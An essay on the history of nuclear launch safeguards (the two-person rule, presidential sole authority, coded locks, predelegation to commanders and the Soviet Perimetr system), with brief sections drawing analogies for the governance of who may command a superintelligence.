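Adding a third officer or a sixth capsule would have done little about any of these problems. A third officer who also wanted to sleep would probably have kept quiet too, and a sixth capsule on the same network would have had the same trouble reaching the missiles. When people share habits, equipment or superiors who ignore violations, adding more people reduces the chance that everyone fails together much less than it would if they failed independently.

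### Why the president is exempt

A launch officer needs a colleague's help to turn the switches, but the two-person rule does not apply to the president, who can order a launch without anyone's consent.

Defenders of this arrangement distinguish the authority to order a launch from the ability to perform one. As Lewis and Tertrais explain, the two-person rule divides the ability among several people, which makes it more likely that they will use the weapons only when the proper authority orders it. On this view, exempting the president is consistent with the rule, which exists to ensure that only the president's decision counts. The president, unlike launch officers, has a mandate to decide on war, and requiring someone else's consent would change who holds the authority.

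Wellerstein objects that a two-person rule is standard in every other nuclear weapons context, because trusting any one person is dangerous. If people think the current system is safe because officers would refuse a terrible order, he asks, why not make that veto formal? An informal veto adds uncertainty to an already dangerous situation, because nobody knows in advance who would use it or when. Blair's *Loose cannons* (2020) similarly says that the president's "unfettered authority" and an unstable nuclear posture together create an existential risk, and calls for a reconfigured chain of command.

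The defence explains why the rule for launch crews does not automatically extend to the president. But it doesn't show that a president is any less likely than a launch officer to be drunk, confused or wrong, and presidents do not have to pass the screening that launch officers do. Wellerstein seems right on that point.

A second person who had to approve a president's launch order would have a much harder job than the second officer in a missile capsule. The officer compares a colleague's actions with a checklist and an authenticated message, so it is usually clear whether something is wrong. The person checking the president would have to decide, possibly within minutes, whether a nuclear strike is justified. That is a political and moral judgment that no checklist can settle, and the second person could be wrong when the president is right. Reformers who want a second signature are therefore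 asking for a second decision-maker, and they need a stronger argument than the rule's success in missile capsules.

### The lesson for a superintelligence

The two-person rule works because a launch normally requires a second person to act, and that person can refuse. A superintelligence that carried out orders by itself would not need anyone else to act. Its designers would have to build the rule into the way it accepts orders, for example by making it treat an order as invalid until a second authorized person approves it. Some have proposed requiring two people for access to the files that contain the model. That would help against theft, but a single commander could still give the system a terrible order.

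## Coded locks on weapons: permissive action links

Two launch officers can defeat the two-person rule by agreeing to break it, at least inside their own capsule. A permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock on the weapon, doesn't depend on the good behaviour of the people who guard or carry the weapon, because they normally don't have the code. The United States developed these locks in the early 1960s because many of the nuclear weapons it had stationed in Europe were within reach of its allies.

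### American weapons on allied bases

NATO planned to have allied aircraft and missiles deliver American warheads in wartime. Some allied squadrons kept four aircraft ready to take off at short notice with American bombs. American law required the United States to keep custody of the weapons until war began, so American soldiers guarded them, but the aircraft and pilots belonged to the allies.

Late in 1960 five members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961), which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, visited more than fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey, to see how the custody system worked. Representative Chet Holifield, who led the group, wrote to Kennedy the following February and called the system "fictional". He asked the new president to consider the risks of unauthorised use and accidental detonation, and pointed out problems at the Jupiter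 missile bases in Italy and Turkey. Consultants from Los Alamos and Livermore, the American weapons laboratories, had helped with the group's report, which suggested ways to make the weapons safer.

Besides the worry about allies, there was the danger that front-line commanders might fire without permission if a stronger conventional army overran them. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, mentions this danger in a commentary reprinted by OpEdNews (2020).

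Kennedy took up the problem quickly. In April 1961 he issued a directive on securing the weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorised use, as the Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List* shows. In August, as the Berlin crisis worsened, he asked for urgent measures to strengthen control. According to the National Security Archive, he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, also stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans to install PALs. They feared that an ally would seize a weapon or that a "psychotic" would try to fire one. By 1 May 1962 Kennedy had decided to resume the shipments, and officials explained the decision to Holifield and his colleagues at the *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962).

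### Kennedy's order of June 1962

Kennedy issued the order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), on 6 June. It came with a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who had reviewed what the available locks could do and what they would cost.

Wiesner thought a lock could serve four purposes, each technically harder than the one before. It could stop a lone psychotic, which he thought existing measures already did at least partly. It could meet the legal and political requirements of American control, a question he left to others. It could keep American or allied troops from using the weapons without permission during a crisis or a battle, and he expected the available locks to deter this. Finally, it could make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it by force, but Wiesner wrote that engineers would first have to develop a weapon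 that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

He gave Kennedy five options. The narrowest covered the Jupiter missiles and the bombs for allied aircraft on quick alert, and cost $2.9 million. Kennedy chose the widest, which cost about $23 million and would take until August 1964. It covered every nuclear weapon the United States had sent or would send to NATO commands, including those for US forces. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme top priority.

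Kennedy's order did not cover missiles based in the United States. People retelling the history often miss this, and it matters for the later argument about Minuteman.

### How the locks work

The first locks were simple. Bombs for aircraft and warheads for longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock, which kept the weapon from working until someone entered a preset number. Some bombs could not easily take that device, so technicians would fit a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, without which the bomb would not work. Crews would keep the plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and 8-inch shells, in safes designed to self-destruct. The programme had no lock for the Davy Crockett, a weapon too small to fit easily with one. It was also likely to be stationed near the front, where a desperate commander might be most tempted to fire.

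A thief can try to open such a lock by guessing its code. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, and someone who tried one every ten seconds would get through them all in about 28 hours. Later locks therefore limit the number of wrong tries. With a limit of ten, the thief's chance of guessing a four-digit code falls to one in a thousand, and longer codes reduce it much further.

The thief could also leave the lock alone and rewire the weapon around it. Wiesner anticipated this and recommended an electronic lock built directly into the electronics of all future weapons. Unlike a padlock over a socket, which can be cut off, such a lock can't be removed without interfering with parts the weapon needs. In his slides, Steven Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has studied PALs, quotes a weapons designer as saying that bypassing one should be about as hard as taking out a patient's tonsils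 from the wrong end.

By the 1990s some weapons could also disable themselves. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, describes a command that lets a crew disable critical parts of a warhead, and protection systems that may detect tampering and do the same automatically. The manual claims only that PALs "delay" unauthorised people from setting off a nuclear explosion. The delay gives soldiers time to recover a stolen bomb, but a foreign government with good laboratories and plenty of time might still take the bomb apart and reuse the nuclear material.

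American land-based missiles have a related device, part of the missile system, that requires a code before the missile will launch. Many writers call this device a PAL too, but strictly speaking, a PAL is in the warhead and requires a code before the warhead will arm.

### Who has the code

A lock only restrains people who don't have the code, so its effect depends on who does. Wiesner told Kennedy that any level of command could hold the code, from a distant headquarters to, if circumstances required, the American officer guarding the weapon. If that officer held it, Wiesner noted, the weapon would be as ready for use as it had been without a lock. It would also be about as poorly protected against unauthorized use by that officer.

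The National Security Agency and Strategic Command supply the codes for today's Minuteman missiles, according to Air Force Global Strike Command. A crew receives the unlocking code only with the launch order, so it cannot fire without headquarters. The lock does much less to stop a headquarters from firing without the president, because the people there can presumably obtain the codes. Procedure and the two-person rule have to prevent that.

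In NATO, American units guard the locked weapons meant for allied forces. According to the Department of Defense, they hand over a weapon only when a valid order has come through both the NATO and American chains of command. An ally that wanted to use a weapon alone would have to get past the guards as well as the lock.

### Why commanders resisted

A coded lock strengthens negative control, but it can also stop a valid order from being carried out if the code arrives garbled, is entered wrongly, or never arrives. Jeffrey Lewis, quoted by the popular history site Commonplace Facts (2020), says that Strategic Air Command in particular tended to resist technical safeguards because they might make the weapons harder to use.

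Wiesner had tried to answer this concern in 1962. He thought the devices were too simple to make the weapons themselves less reliable, and that headquarters could send the number wherever it could send an order to fire. If it could not send an order, he added, there was presumably no control over the weapons anyway.

This answer works well for a crew that is waiting for an order, because a code sent in the same message as the order will usually arrive with it. The lock mainly hinders a crew that has heard nothing, perhaps because the enemy has destroyed every headquarters. That crew cannot fire its missiles even if they are undamaged. This is what a president wants if nobody is to act without him, but a general who expects the first strike to hit Washington may think the lock lets the enemy disable the force by destroying a few buildings. The two sides were therefore arguing partly about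 hardware and partly about whether crews should ever be able to fire without hearing from anyone.

Wiesner also suggested releasing the codes to officers in the field if circumstances demanded it. That would satisfy a worried general, but those circumstances would probably be a severe crisis or a war, when a frightened commander is most likely to fire without permission.

### The dispute over the zeros

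The best-known story about these locks is that the code for America's Minuteman missiles was 00000000. It comes from Bruce Blair, who the National Park Service says was a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974.

*Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) describes a conversation between Blair and Robert McNamara, the defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson. McNamara said he had personally ensured that Minuteman missiles got locks, which he considered essential. Blair replied that everyone knew the combination, because Strategic Air Command had set it to zeros. McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged". Blair remembered a checklist that required crews to check that nobody had accidentally dialled any digit other than zero. Blair dated the first real use of the locks to 1977.

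The story spread in the press in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked whether it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported the military's reply that a code of eight zeros had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile.

In 2015 Blair answered with Air Force manuals. In the June 1973 edition, the code switches were normally set to 00000000, and the launch checklist had a step for turning the switch that unlocked the missiles but none for entering a code. In the March 1978 edition, the switches had a different normal setting, and the checklist had a new step for entering an unlock code. The manuals cover different models of Minuteman, so the comparison isn't perfect. But Strategic Air Command's official history, which records the 1977 change, refers to the capsules' "independent launch capability" before that change.

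This is strong evidence for the most important part of Blair's claim, that before 1977 a crew needed no code from outside to unlock its missiles. It is less certain that the zeros were the code. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch released a "secure code" to the panel that sent the command, and the official history mentions a code that the Air Force kept in the capsule. The equipment may have stored the working code, and the zeros may have been only the resting position of the dials. The denial might then be literally true, but it would still be misleading, because the crew could unlock the missiles by turning a switch either way.

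The evidence that the Air Force defied its civilian superiors is weaker. Kennedy's 1962 order covered weapons in NATO rather than Minuteman missiles, though popular versions of the story say the Air Force disobeyed it. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that more than a year later, officials were still postponing a decision on Minuteman until they had a feasibility report. McNamara may have ordered the locks after that, but the evidence is his own recollection four decades later, as Blair reported it. Lewis reviewed Blair's information and, according to Commonplace Facts, thought Blair was right about the larger story of Air Force resistance.

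Even with the code set to all zeros, the two-person rule prevented any one officer from starting a war. But if Blair reported him accurately, McNamara believed for years in a safeguard that did nothing. He knew that the lock existed but seems never to have checked who had the code.

### Submarines and British weapons

American ballistic missile submarines went without coded locks for decades. Locks are less needed at sea because a thief can hardly steal a warhead from a submerged submarine. They are also more likely to block an authorized launch there, because a radio message carrying the unlock code has more trouble reaching a submarine than a silo. The Navy relied instead on the number of people needed for a launch and on their discipline.

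It is hard to tell from public documents when this changed. The 1996 Department of Defense manual lists coded systems for bombs, land-based missiles, and cruise missiles carried by bombers and submarines, but none for submarine-launched ballistic missiles. The chapter is short, so the omission is weak evidence that they had none. In 1995 Lord Kennet, a member of the House of Lords, assumed that all American nuclear weapons had coded devices of some kind. More recently, the UK Defence Journal described American Trident missiles as protected by PAL technology, but this may be a loose description of a code used elsewhere in the launch procedure.

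Kennet asked whether Britain's Trident missiles would have such locks. The government declined to comment in detail, according to Hansard (1995), the record of Parliament. The answer came out in 2007, when the BBC reported that a British submarine commander could in theory launch without a code from the prime minister. In AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007), the Ministry of Defence argued that such locks were "not relevant" to Trident, because key members of a crew of 150 must coordinate to launch and would first have to be satisfied that the prime minister had ordered it.

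Britain's air-dropped bombs had even less protection. According to the UK Defence Journal, a person armed one by inserting a key into a simple lock like those on bicycles. Britain withdrew the last of these bombs in 1998. The journal says a Trident commander can still launch with the crew's support without being sent a code, but the government keeps the details secret.

Although British submarines lack this lock, encryption can help their crews check that an order is real. Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who once handled nuclear policy at the ministry, describes in *United Kingdom* a communications system with its own encryption and several fallback routes. But encryption can't physically stop a crew from firing without an order. Only the prime minister may order a British nuclear strike, as The Japan Times (2025) notes, but HMS Vanguard carries its launch key on board. In March 2025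 the captain showed Prime Minister Keir Starmer where it is kept.

The ministry's argument has some force, because a rogue captain would need help from many people who know the rules, and some of them would probably refuse. The argument is weaker if the whole crew makes the same mistake, such as wrongly concluding that London has been destroyed and that the prime minister's sealed letter now applies. A lock that needed a code from London would prevent a launch in that case, but it would also prevent one if London really had been destroyed, which helps explain why Britain might prefer to trust the crew.

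### The lesson for a superintelligence

A coded lock keeps a weapon from being used without the code, so a thief or a mutinous unit gains little by seizing one. A similar lock on a superintelligence, perhaps in the chips that run it, could make a stolen system useless to the thief and stop its own engineers from using it for their own purposes. But the lock gives no protection against the person entitled to the code, and if that person is reckless, a better lock only makes it harder for anyone else to take the system away.

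## Authority to launch given in advance to military commanders

A coded lock can make an undamaged missile useless if the people who hold the code are dead. Sole authority has the same weakness, because an enemy might hope to escape retaliation by killing the president and cutting off the successors. Predelegation authorizes military commanders in advance to launch, so a decapitation attack has to reach all of them as well, but any one of them could start a nuclear war by mistake.

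### What Eisenhower authorized

American policy allowed for advance authorization in 1956. *NSC 5602/1, "Basic National Security Policy"* (Wellerstein, 2020) quotes a paragraph that left the president to determine "such authorization as may be given in advance". The first authorization came that April and covered air defence, according to *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a 1958 analysis by the executive secretary of the National Security Council. Eisenhower considered advance permission for this use "a very much less serious matter" because the weapons would explode in the upper atmosphere or out at sea.

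On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much broader authorization. It added defence against attack from the sea, defence of American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. But it would not take effect until the Pentagon wrote detailed instructions, the State Department agreed to them, and Eisenhower approved them.

That took more than two years, partly because Eisenhower kept asking how a commander might interpret the wording. In June 1958 he objected that giving authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out" (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, predicted that the instructions would leak to allies, who might then restrict nuclear use or try to expel American forces. Eisenhower relied on secrecy to prevent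 this. Only six or seven commanders would read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* shows that Eisenhower was still worried that December. He wondered whether a commander would suddenly decide, if an enemy submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, that he had to destroy targets on land to save the rest of his force. Eisenhower also mentioned the Panay, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the kind of incident he did not want anyone to treat as a major attack.

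His officials had by then narrowed the draft. An earlier version let commanders strike all attacking forces, including those inside Soviet or Chinese territory, and Lay had warned that with long-range weapons this could amount to retaliation. The new version allowed pursuit into any territory except the Soviet Union, where it was allowed only if the United States itself had been attacked.

In late 1959 Eisenhower approved instructions that let the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command use nuclear weapons when there was clearly no time for the president or a successor to decide. The secretary of defense could also order retaliation for a nuclear attack if he could reach neither, according to the National Security Archive (2001). In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the Joint Chiefs told each commander to ensure that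 nobody assumed this authority "through accident or misinformation". The authority would lapse as soon as the commander could communicate with the president or a successor.

Commanders' duty to consult the president varied with the target. McGeorge Bundy summarized the rules for President Johnson in September 1964, when they were still essentially the same as under Eisenhower. The table is based on the National Security Archive's account of his memorandum.

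| Situation | What a commander could attack | Duty to consult first |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers approaching the United States, or submarines about to fire missiles at it | The attackers, in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas | None |
| Major attack on American forces abroad | The hostile forces, but not Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack | Every effort to reach the president |
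| Soviet strategic attack on the United States | Soviet territory, if the president was out of reach | Every effort to reach the president |

A commander had to make "every effort" only if this was "consistent with the preservation of his command", so an officer who expected missiles to hit his headquarters within minutes could presumably stop trying.

The conditions also left much to his judgment. An attack on forces abroad did not have to be nuclear, so the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first if Soviet tanks had suddenly overwhelmed American troops in West Germany. Lay noticed that the draft counted a single submarine trying to slip into a major American port as an attack. The draft also let commanders assume that an unidentified attacker belonged to the Soviet bloc, and Lay asked whether the attacker might instead come from a Middle Eastern country.

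### What Kennedy and Johnson kept

Bundy wrote to Kennedy in January 1961, warning that under the arrangement a subordinate commander facing "a substantial Russian military action" could start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president. Kennedy let the instructions stand anyway, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), so they were in force during the Berlin and Cuban crises. In January 1963 Robert McNamara told other officials that a commander might confuse an accidental explosion with an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide to launch. But in March 1964 he recommended that Johnson approve updated instructions, and Johnson did, understanding them to be "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

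The 1964 instructions, code-named Furtherance, were crude about targets. If a nuclear attack on the United States left the president and his successors out of reach, commanders could retaliate against every country allied with Moscow or Beijing, even those that had taken no part in the attack. The only exception was Yugoslavia, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018). The main war plan let the president spare China or particular countries in Eastern Europe, so a commander acting in his absence had less freedom to limit the war.

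It isn't clear that Eisenhower wanted to require strikes on the whole bloc. The Joint Chiefs' instructions to Strategic Air Command during his presidency refer to retaliation against "the enemy identified as responsible for the attack". The broader requirement may have come later, or it may be in passages that censors removed.

Johnson changed the rules in October 1968. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes a meeting at which Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended letting commanders make a limited response against the appropriate country. They also wanted commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. In the record that the National Security Archive published, Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said of the old policy, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved the changes the next day. They narrowed what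 commanders could do but did not reduce the number of commanders who held the authority. The new instructions also set out how a commander's "personal authority" would pass to someone else if he was unavailable.

The later history of predelegation is less certain. Bruce Blair's research indicates that it lasted at least through the late 1980s. Unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* said in 1998 that some elements still existed. Burr wrote in 2012 that the public record did not show whether predelegation survived or whether plans to protect the president's successors had replaced it.

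### How the secret came out

Predelegation became an issue in the 1964 election, when the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, talked about it publicly. Johnson, who had approved the instructions in March, denied that commanders had any such authority. On 22 September Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record.

Daniel Ellsberg, a defence analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, contradicted the official position at a news conference in 1977. The historian David Rosenberg mentioned the advance authority in print in 1983. The first documentary proof came out only in March 1998. Eisenhower's instructions themselves were released in 2001, four decades after he issued them, with some passages still missing.

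### Ellsberg's account of the Pacific

Ellsberg claimed that authority had spread much further down than the presidents intended. He did research for Admiral Harry Felt, the commander in the Pacific. In the interview *Ellsberg* (2017), he said Felt had delegated authority to the Seventh Fleet, whose commanders had delegated it to people below them. These officers could act if they lost contact with their superiors. According to a passage from Ellsberg's book in GPAX's *The Doomsday Machine Summary*, communications with Washington failed every day in the Pacific.

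One of Ellsberg's examples is a major at Kunsan in South Korea, who in 1960 had twelve aircraft armed with 1.1-megaton bombs. In *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, a news report reproduced by Papers Past, Ellsberg said the major believed he could send them to attack their targets in Russia and China. Ellsberg also said he had seen an authorization for the Pacific commander in Eisenhower's own handwriting.

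The declassified papers support part of this. Lay quotes the 1957 authorization as letting authority extend to the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, "but not below that". A delegation to the commander of the Seventh Fleet would have been within that limit, but it might still have needed Eisenhower's approval, since in December 1958 he did not want authority to pass even to the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe without his specific consent. A major at an airfield was far below the limit. The papers that Burr published in 2001 include neither an order from Felt delegating his authority nor the handwritten authorization, so the evidence for the lower ranks is Ellsberg's testimony.

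The major may also have misunderstood his authority, because Ellsberg reports what he felt he could do, not an order he had received. But in 1960 a mistaken belief might have been enough to send the aircraft if the pilots shared it. Kennedy did not order coded locks until 1962, and then only for weapons in NATO commands.

### Soviet commanders in Cuba

The Soviet Union faced a similar problem in October 1962, when an American invasion might have cut off its troops in Cuba from Moscow. Besides the longer-range missiles that caused the crisis, the troops had 98 tactical warheads: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets and six bombs for aircraft (National Security Archive, 2013). Soviet submarines also carried nuclear torpedoes, and the officers of one submarine, B-59, reportedly argued over whether to fire one. The longer-range missiles apparently needed codes from Moscow,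 but commanders in Cuba could physically fire the tactical weapons on their own.

Accounts differ on whether Soviet commanders in Cuba had permission to use tactical nuclear weapons during the 1962 missile crisis. On 8 September 1962 the Soviet defence ministry drafted an order for General Issa Pliyev, who commanded the Soviet forces there. It would have let local commanders use the weapons against an American attack if they could not contact Moscow. Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, never signed it. In 1992 Anatoly Gribkov, a general who had helped plan the deployment, presented the draft at a conference in Havana and said that Malinovsky had given the commanders the same authority orally before they left. Other Soviet veterans of the crisis also said this.

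The leadership in Moscow returned to the question on 22 October. Notes in the Cold War International History Project's *Session of 22 23 Oct 1962* (2022) record a proposal to let Pliyev use tactical nuclear weapons against an airborne landing, but to hold back the strategic missiles until he received orders. Malinovsky advised waiting until one in the morning. Otherwise, he warned, "they", apparently the Americans, would have grounds for using atomic weapons. Malinovsky's telegram to Pliyev that day ordered him to prepare to repel an invasion without the missile forces or any nuclear warheads.

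Five days later, Malinovsky (1962), in *Telegram from TROSTNIK to PAVLOV*, which uses the two men's code names, forbade Pliyev to fire any nuclear weapon without orders from Moscow. The National Security Archive treats this as indirect evidence that the commanders had believed they could fire without such orders. But Malinovsky wrote that he was *confirming* a prohibition, which fits equally well with his having excluded the warheads on 22 October. The essay *Warsaw Pact* instead holds that Pliyev had no authority to order nuclear use at any time during the crisis. The documents show that Moscow drafted and discussed predelegation, then forbade nuclear use without its orders. The claim that commanders already had oral permission depends on what veterans remembered thirty years later.

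The tactical warheads stayed in Cuba after the prohibition. Around 5 November Malinovsky told Pliyev to keep them under his command, and for a time Moscow planned to train Cubans to take over the remaining weapons. Then Fidel Castro ordered his gunners to fire on low-flying American aircraft, and told his representative at the United Nations that Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's envoy, decided that Castro was too unpredictable an ally to be given the weapons. He told Castro that an "unpublished law", which he had probably made up, prevented the transfer, and the warheads left by ship on 1 December.

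American intelligence had not detected any of these warheads, so whatever authority Pliyev had to use them could not have deterred the Americans who were planning an invasion.

### Survival and the risk of wrongful use

Secrecy weakens the American case for predelegation in the same way. An enemy who believes that only the president can order retaliation may still be tempted to kill the president. Soviet planners may have guessed that commanders also had this authority, but Johnson had publicly denied it. A secret delegation mainly ensures that somebody can retaliate once deterrence has failed, which seems a much weaker reason to accept the risk.

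Suppose, for illustration, that seven commanders can each order a strike alone, and each has an even chance of surviving a surprise attack. The chance that all seven die is 1 in 128. If each also has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of wrongly ordering a strike, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 7 in 1,000. With fourteen commanders, the chance of losing all of them falls to about 1 in 16,000, but the yearly chance of a wrongful order roughly doubles. The first few extra commanders therefore provide most of the protection against decapitation, while each further commander adds nearly as much risk of a wrongful order as the last.

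The calculation assumes that the commanders survive and make mistakes independently. In practice one attack might destroy several headquarters, and one false alarm might mislead several commanders.

Eisenhower's conditions were meant to limit the danger, since a commander who could reach the White House had no delegated authority to use. But a commander who could not get through had to judge, with poor information and very little time, whether an attack had really happened and whether the president was really out of reach. If Ellsberg is right, bad radio conditions put the president out of reach of commanders in the Pacific every day.

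Succession is a less risky remedy for decapitation than giving commanders authority in advance, because only one person holds the authority at a time. It still requires everyone to know who comes next. When Johnson discussed Furtherance with the Joint Chiefs in March 1964, an aide's notes listed the order of authority as the president, the vice president and then McNamara. The country had no vice president that year, and by law the Speaker of the House was next in line. Burr thinks the officials were following the military chain of command instead. In a real attack, the Speaker and McNamara might both have claimed the right to decide.

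### AI and the pressure to spread authority again

Advances in AI could make decapitation easier. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that if the United States came to fear assassination by AI-enabled drones, it might decide that it was too risky for only one person to hold launch authority, and delegate it to others. They also consider AI-assisted cyberattacks on the systems that transmit launch orders. States might go further and build systems that retaliate automatically, as the Soviet Union partly did with Perimetr. Goldstein and Salib don't recommend such measures, which they expect would substantially raise the risk of accidental or rogue launch.

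They are also unsure how vulnerable nuclear forces would be. Killing a president would disrupt the American system only until officials established who the successor was. The argument for giving more people authority to launch is therefore strongest if an attacker could remove the whole line of succession at once, or keep it out of contact for long enough to matter.

Predelegating launch authority to guard against a cyberattack could make such an attack more dangerous. If commanders may launch when they lose contact with the president, an attacker who cuts communications creates one of the conditions for launch, perhaps without meaning to. If the attacker also corrupts the warning data, a commander might wrongly conclude that both conditions have been met. More robust communications and a clearer line of succession seem a better first response, because they would reduce the danger of decapitation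 without adding anyone who could start a war by mistake.

### The lesson for a superintelligence

For decades, several American commanders as well as the president had the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, and some junior officers may have believed they had it too, while the public was told that only the president did. A law or company charter naming the commander of a superintelligence would likewise be weak evidence of who could actually command it. Outsiders would also need to know whose credentials the system accepts and what standing instructions it has, because broad instructions to act without asking give the system itself a kind of authority in advance.

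## Perimetr, the Soviet and Russian system for retaliating after the leaders are dead

Perimetr, often spelled Perimeter, is meant to let Russia retaliate for a nuclear attack that has killed its leaders or cut them off. The Soviet Union built it to deal with the same danger that had led American presidents to predelegate. Unlike the American arrangement, it passes authority to a small crew in a bunker, and only after the leadership has activated the system in a crisis. Most of the evidence suggests that the Soviet-era system needed a human to launch a nuclear strike, although many people know Perimetr as the Dead Hand and believe it can launch one with nobody involved.

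### Why the Soviet Union built it

In the late 1960s, rival Soviet missile designers disagreed about how the country should use its missiles in a war. A high-level commission recommended absorbing a first strike and then retaliating, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). Soviet planners also considered firing on warning but rejected it. The country had no radars near the United States, so a warning would have left its leaders very little time. American missiles were also too inaccurate in the 1970s to destroy most of the Soviet force. The planners could accept heavy losses. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

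This strategy only works if somebody can give the order after an attack, so a strike that killed the leaders could defeat it even if the missiles survived in their silos. Blair (1993) says in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that Soviet designers devised Perimetr in the 1970s to keep a sudden strike from paralysing the arsenal in this way.

The danger looked worse after late 1983, when the United States began to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet leaders feared that these could reach Moscow within minutes. The Pershings made Perimetr more urgent, but they can't be the original reason for it, since its design was already under way. The system went on duty in January 1985.

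Perimetr was also supposed to spare the leaders a hasty decision. Suppose a general secretary gets a doubtful warning of an attack and believes he will be dead in ten minutes. He has a strong reason to fire at once if nobody can retaliate without him, but if a crew in a bunker can do it later, he can wait and see whether anything explodes. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear communications, gave this rationale to *Wired* in 2009. Podvig's account of the procedure supports it, because the command that activates the system does not launch anything, so leaders could send it on fairly weak evidence.

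### How it works

In peacetime, Soviet missiles were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leadership first had to send what Podvig calls a preliminary command, which probably needed the agreement of the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. This command opened the channels for a launch order and authorised at least one reserve command post to give that order itself if certain conditions held.

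Blair describes the same step as a "fail deadly" message from the General Staff to a special radio station. The message contained part of the codes that unlock the missiles. Until it arrived, the station's crew could presumably do nothing with the weapons, so they could not have mutinied and used Perimetr to start a war in peacetime.

After activation, the reserve post needed evidence of a nuclear attack. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a network of radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors that would detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The post also had to establish that it had lost contact with the leadership and with the General Staff's central command post. If both conditions were met, authority to launch passed to the crew in the bunker.

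The crew could order a launch even if the attack had destroyed the telephone lines and cables to the missile bases. According to Blair, a buried low-frequency antenna would send the order to launch sites as far as 600 miles away, where rockets carried radio equipment in place of warheads. These rockets would fly over the Soviet missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting launch orders directly to the missiles below, which would fire without any action by local crews.

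American intelligence watched a test of Perimetr on 13 November 1984, when two Soviet missiles took off 40 minutes apart. Blair's sources later explained the sequence. A simulated war room in Leningrad activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of an SS-18, a heavy intercontinental missile, in Kazakhstan. The SS-18 then launched and flew to a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula.

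Podvig says the designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Waiting for explosions removes many of the false alarms that come from radars and satellites. But a single explosion could meet both conditions. If an accident or a terrorist attack set off one nuclear weapon in Moscow during a crisis, the sensors would detect it and the leadership would fall silent. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might not have retaliated for a single explosion, because they would have presumed it was accidental, but with the leaders dead, the crew would have had to make that judgment.

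Perimetr also seems to offer little protection against a complete surprise, because an attack that killed the leaders before they had activated the system would leave the reserve post without authority.

### Whether it was ever fully automatic

Blair calls the apparatus "totally automated" apart from a small team that carries out "certain mechanical procedures". Podvig replies, in comments under his own post *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), that individual missiles could launch without their local crews, but that this has little to do with whether a machine decides to retaliate. He describes Perimetr as a communication system with no automatic response.

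The journalist David Hoffman's account in his 2009 book *The Dead Hand* is closer to Podvig's. He reports that the designers considered letting computers alone order the launch, but rejected the idea and left the last step to duty officers deep underground.

These accounts are less independent than they look, because much of what the public knows about Perimetr comes from one retired colonel, Yarynich. West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that he gave Blair key details in the early 1990s. He was also one of Hoffman's sources, and Podvig takes the conditions for launch largely from Yarynich's 2003 book on nuclear command. Blair also had other sources, including Russians who had designed and operated the system and American officials who confirmed important details.

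The best evidence from outside this circle is a 1985 paper by Oleg Belyakov, who oversaw military industry for the Communist Party's Central Committee. Belyakov complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" that the top command would activate in a crisis. He would hardly have asked for such a system if Perimetr, which went on duty that same year, had already been one. Podvig concludes from such documents that the idea never had enough support among the leadership and that Soviet forces never operated in this way. Belyakov's complaint also suggests that the designers' rejection of a crewless version was not quite final.

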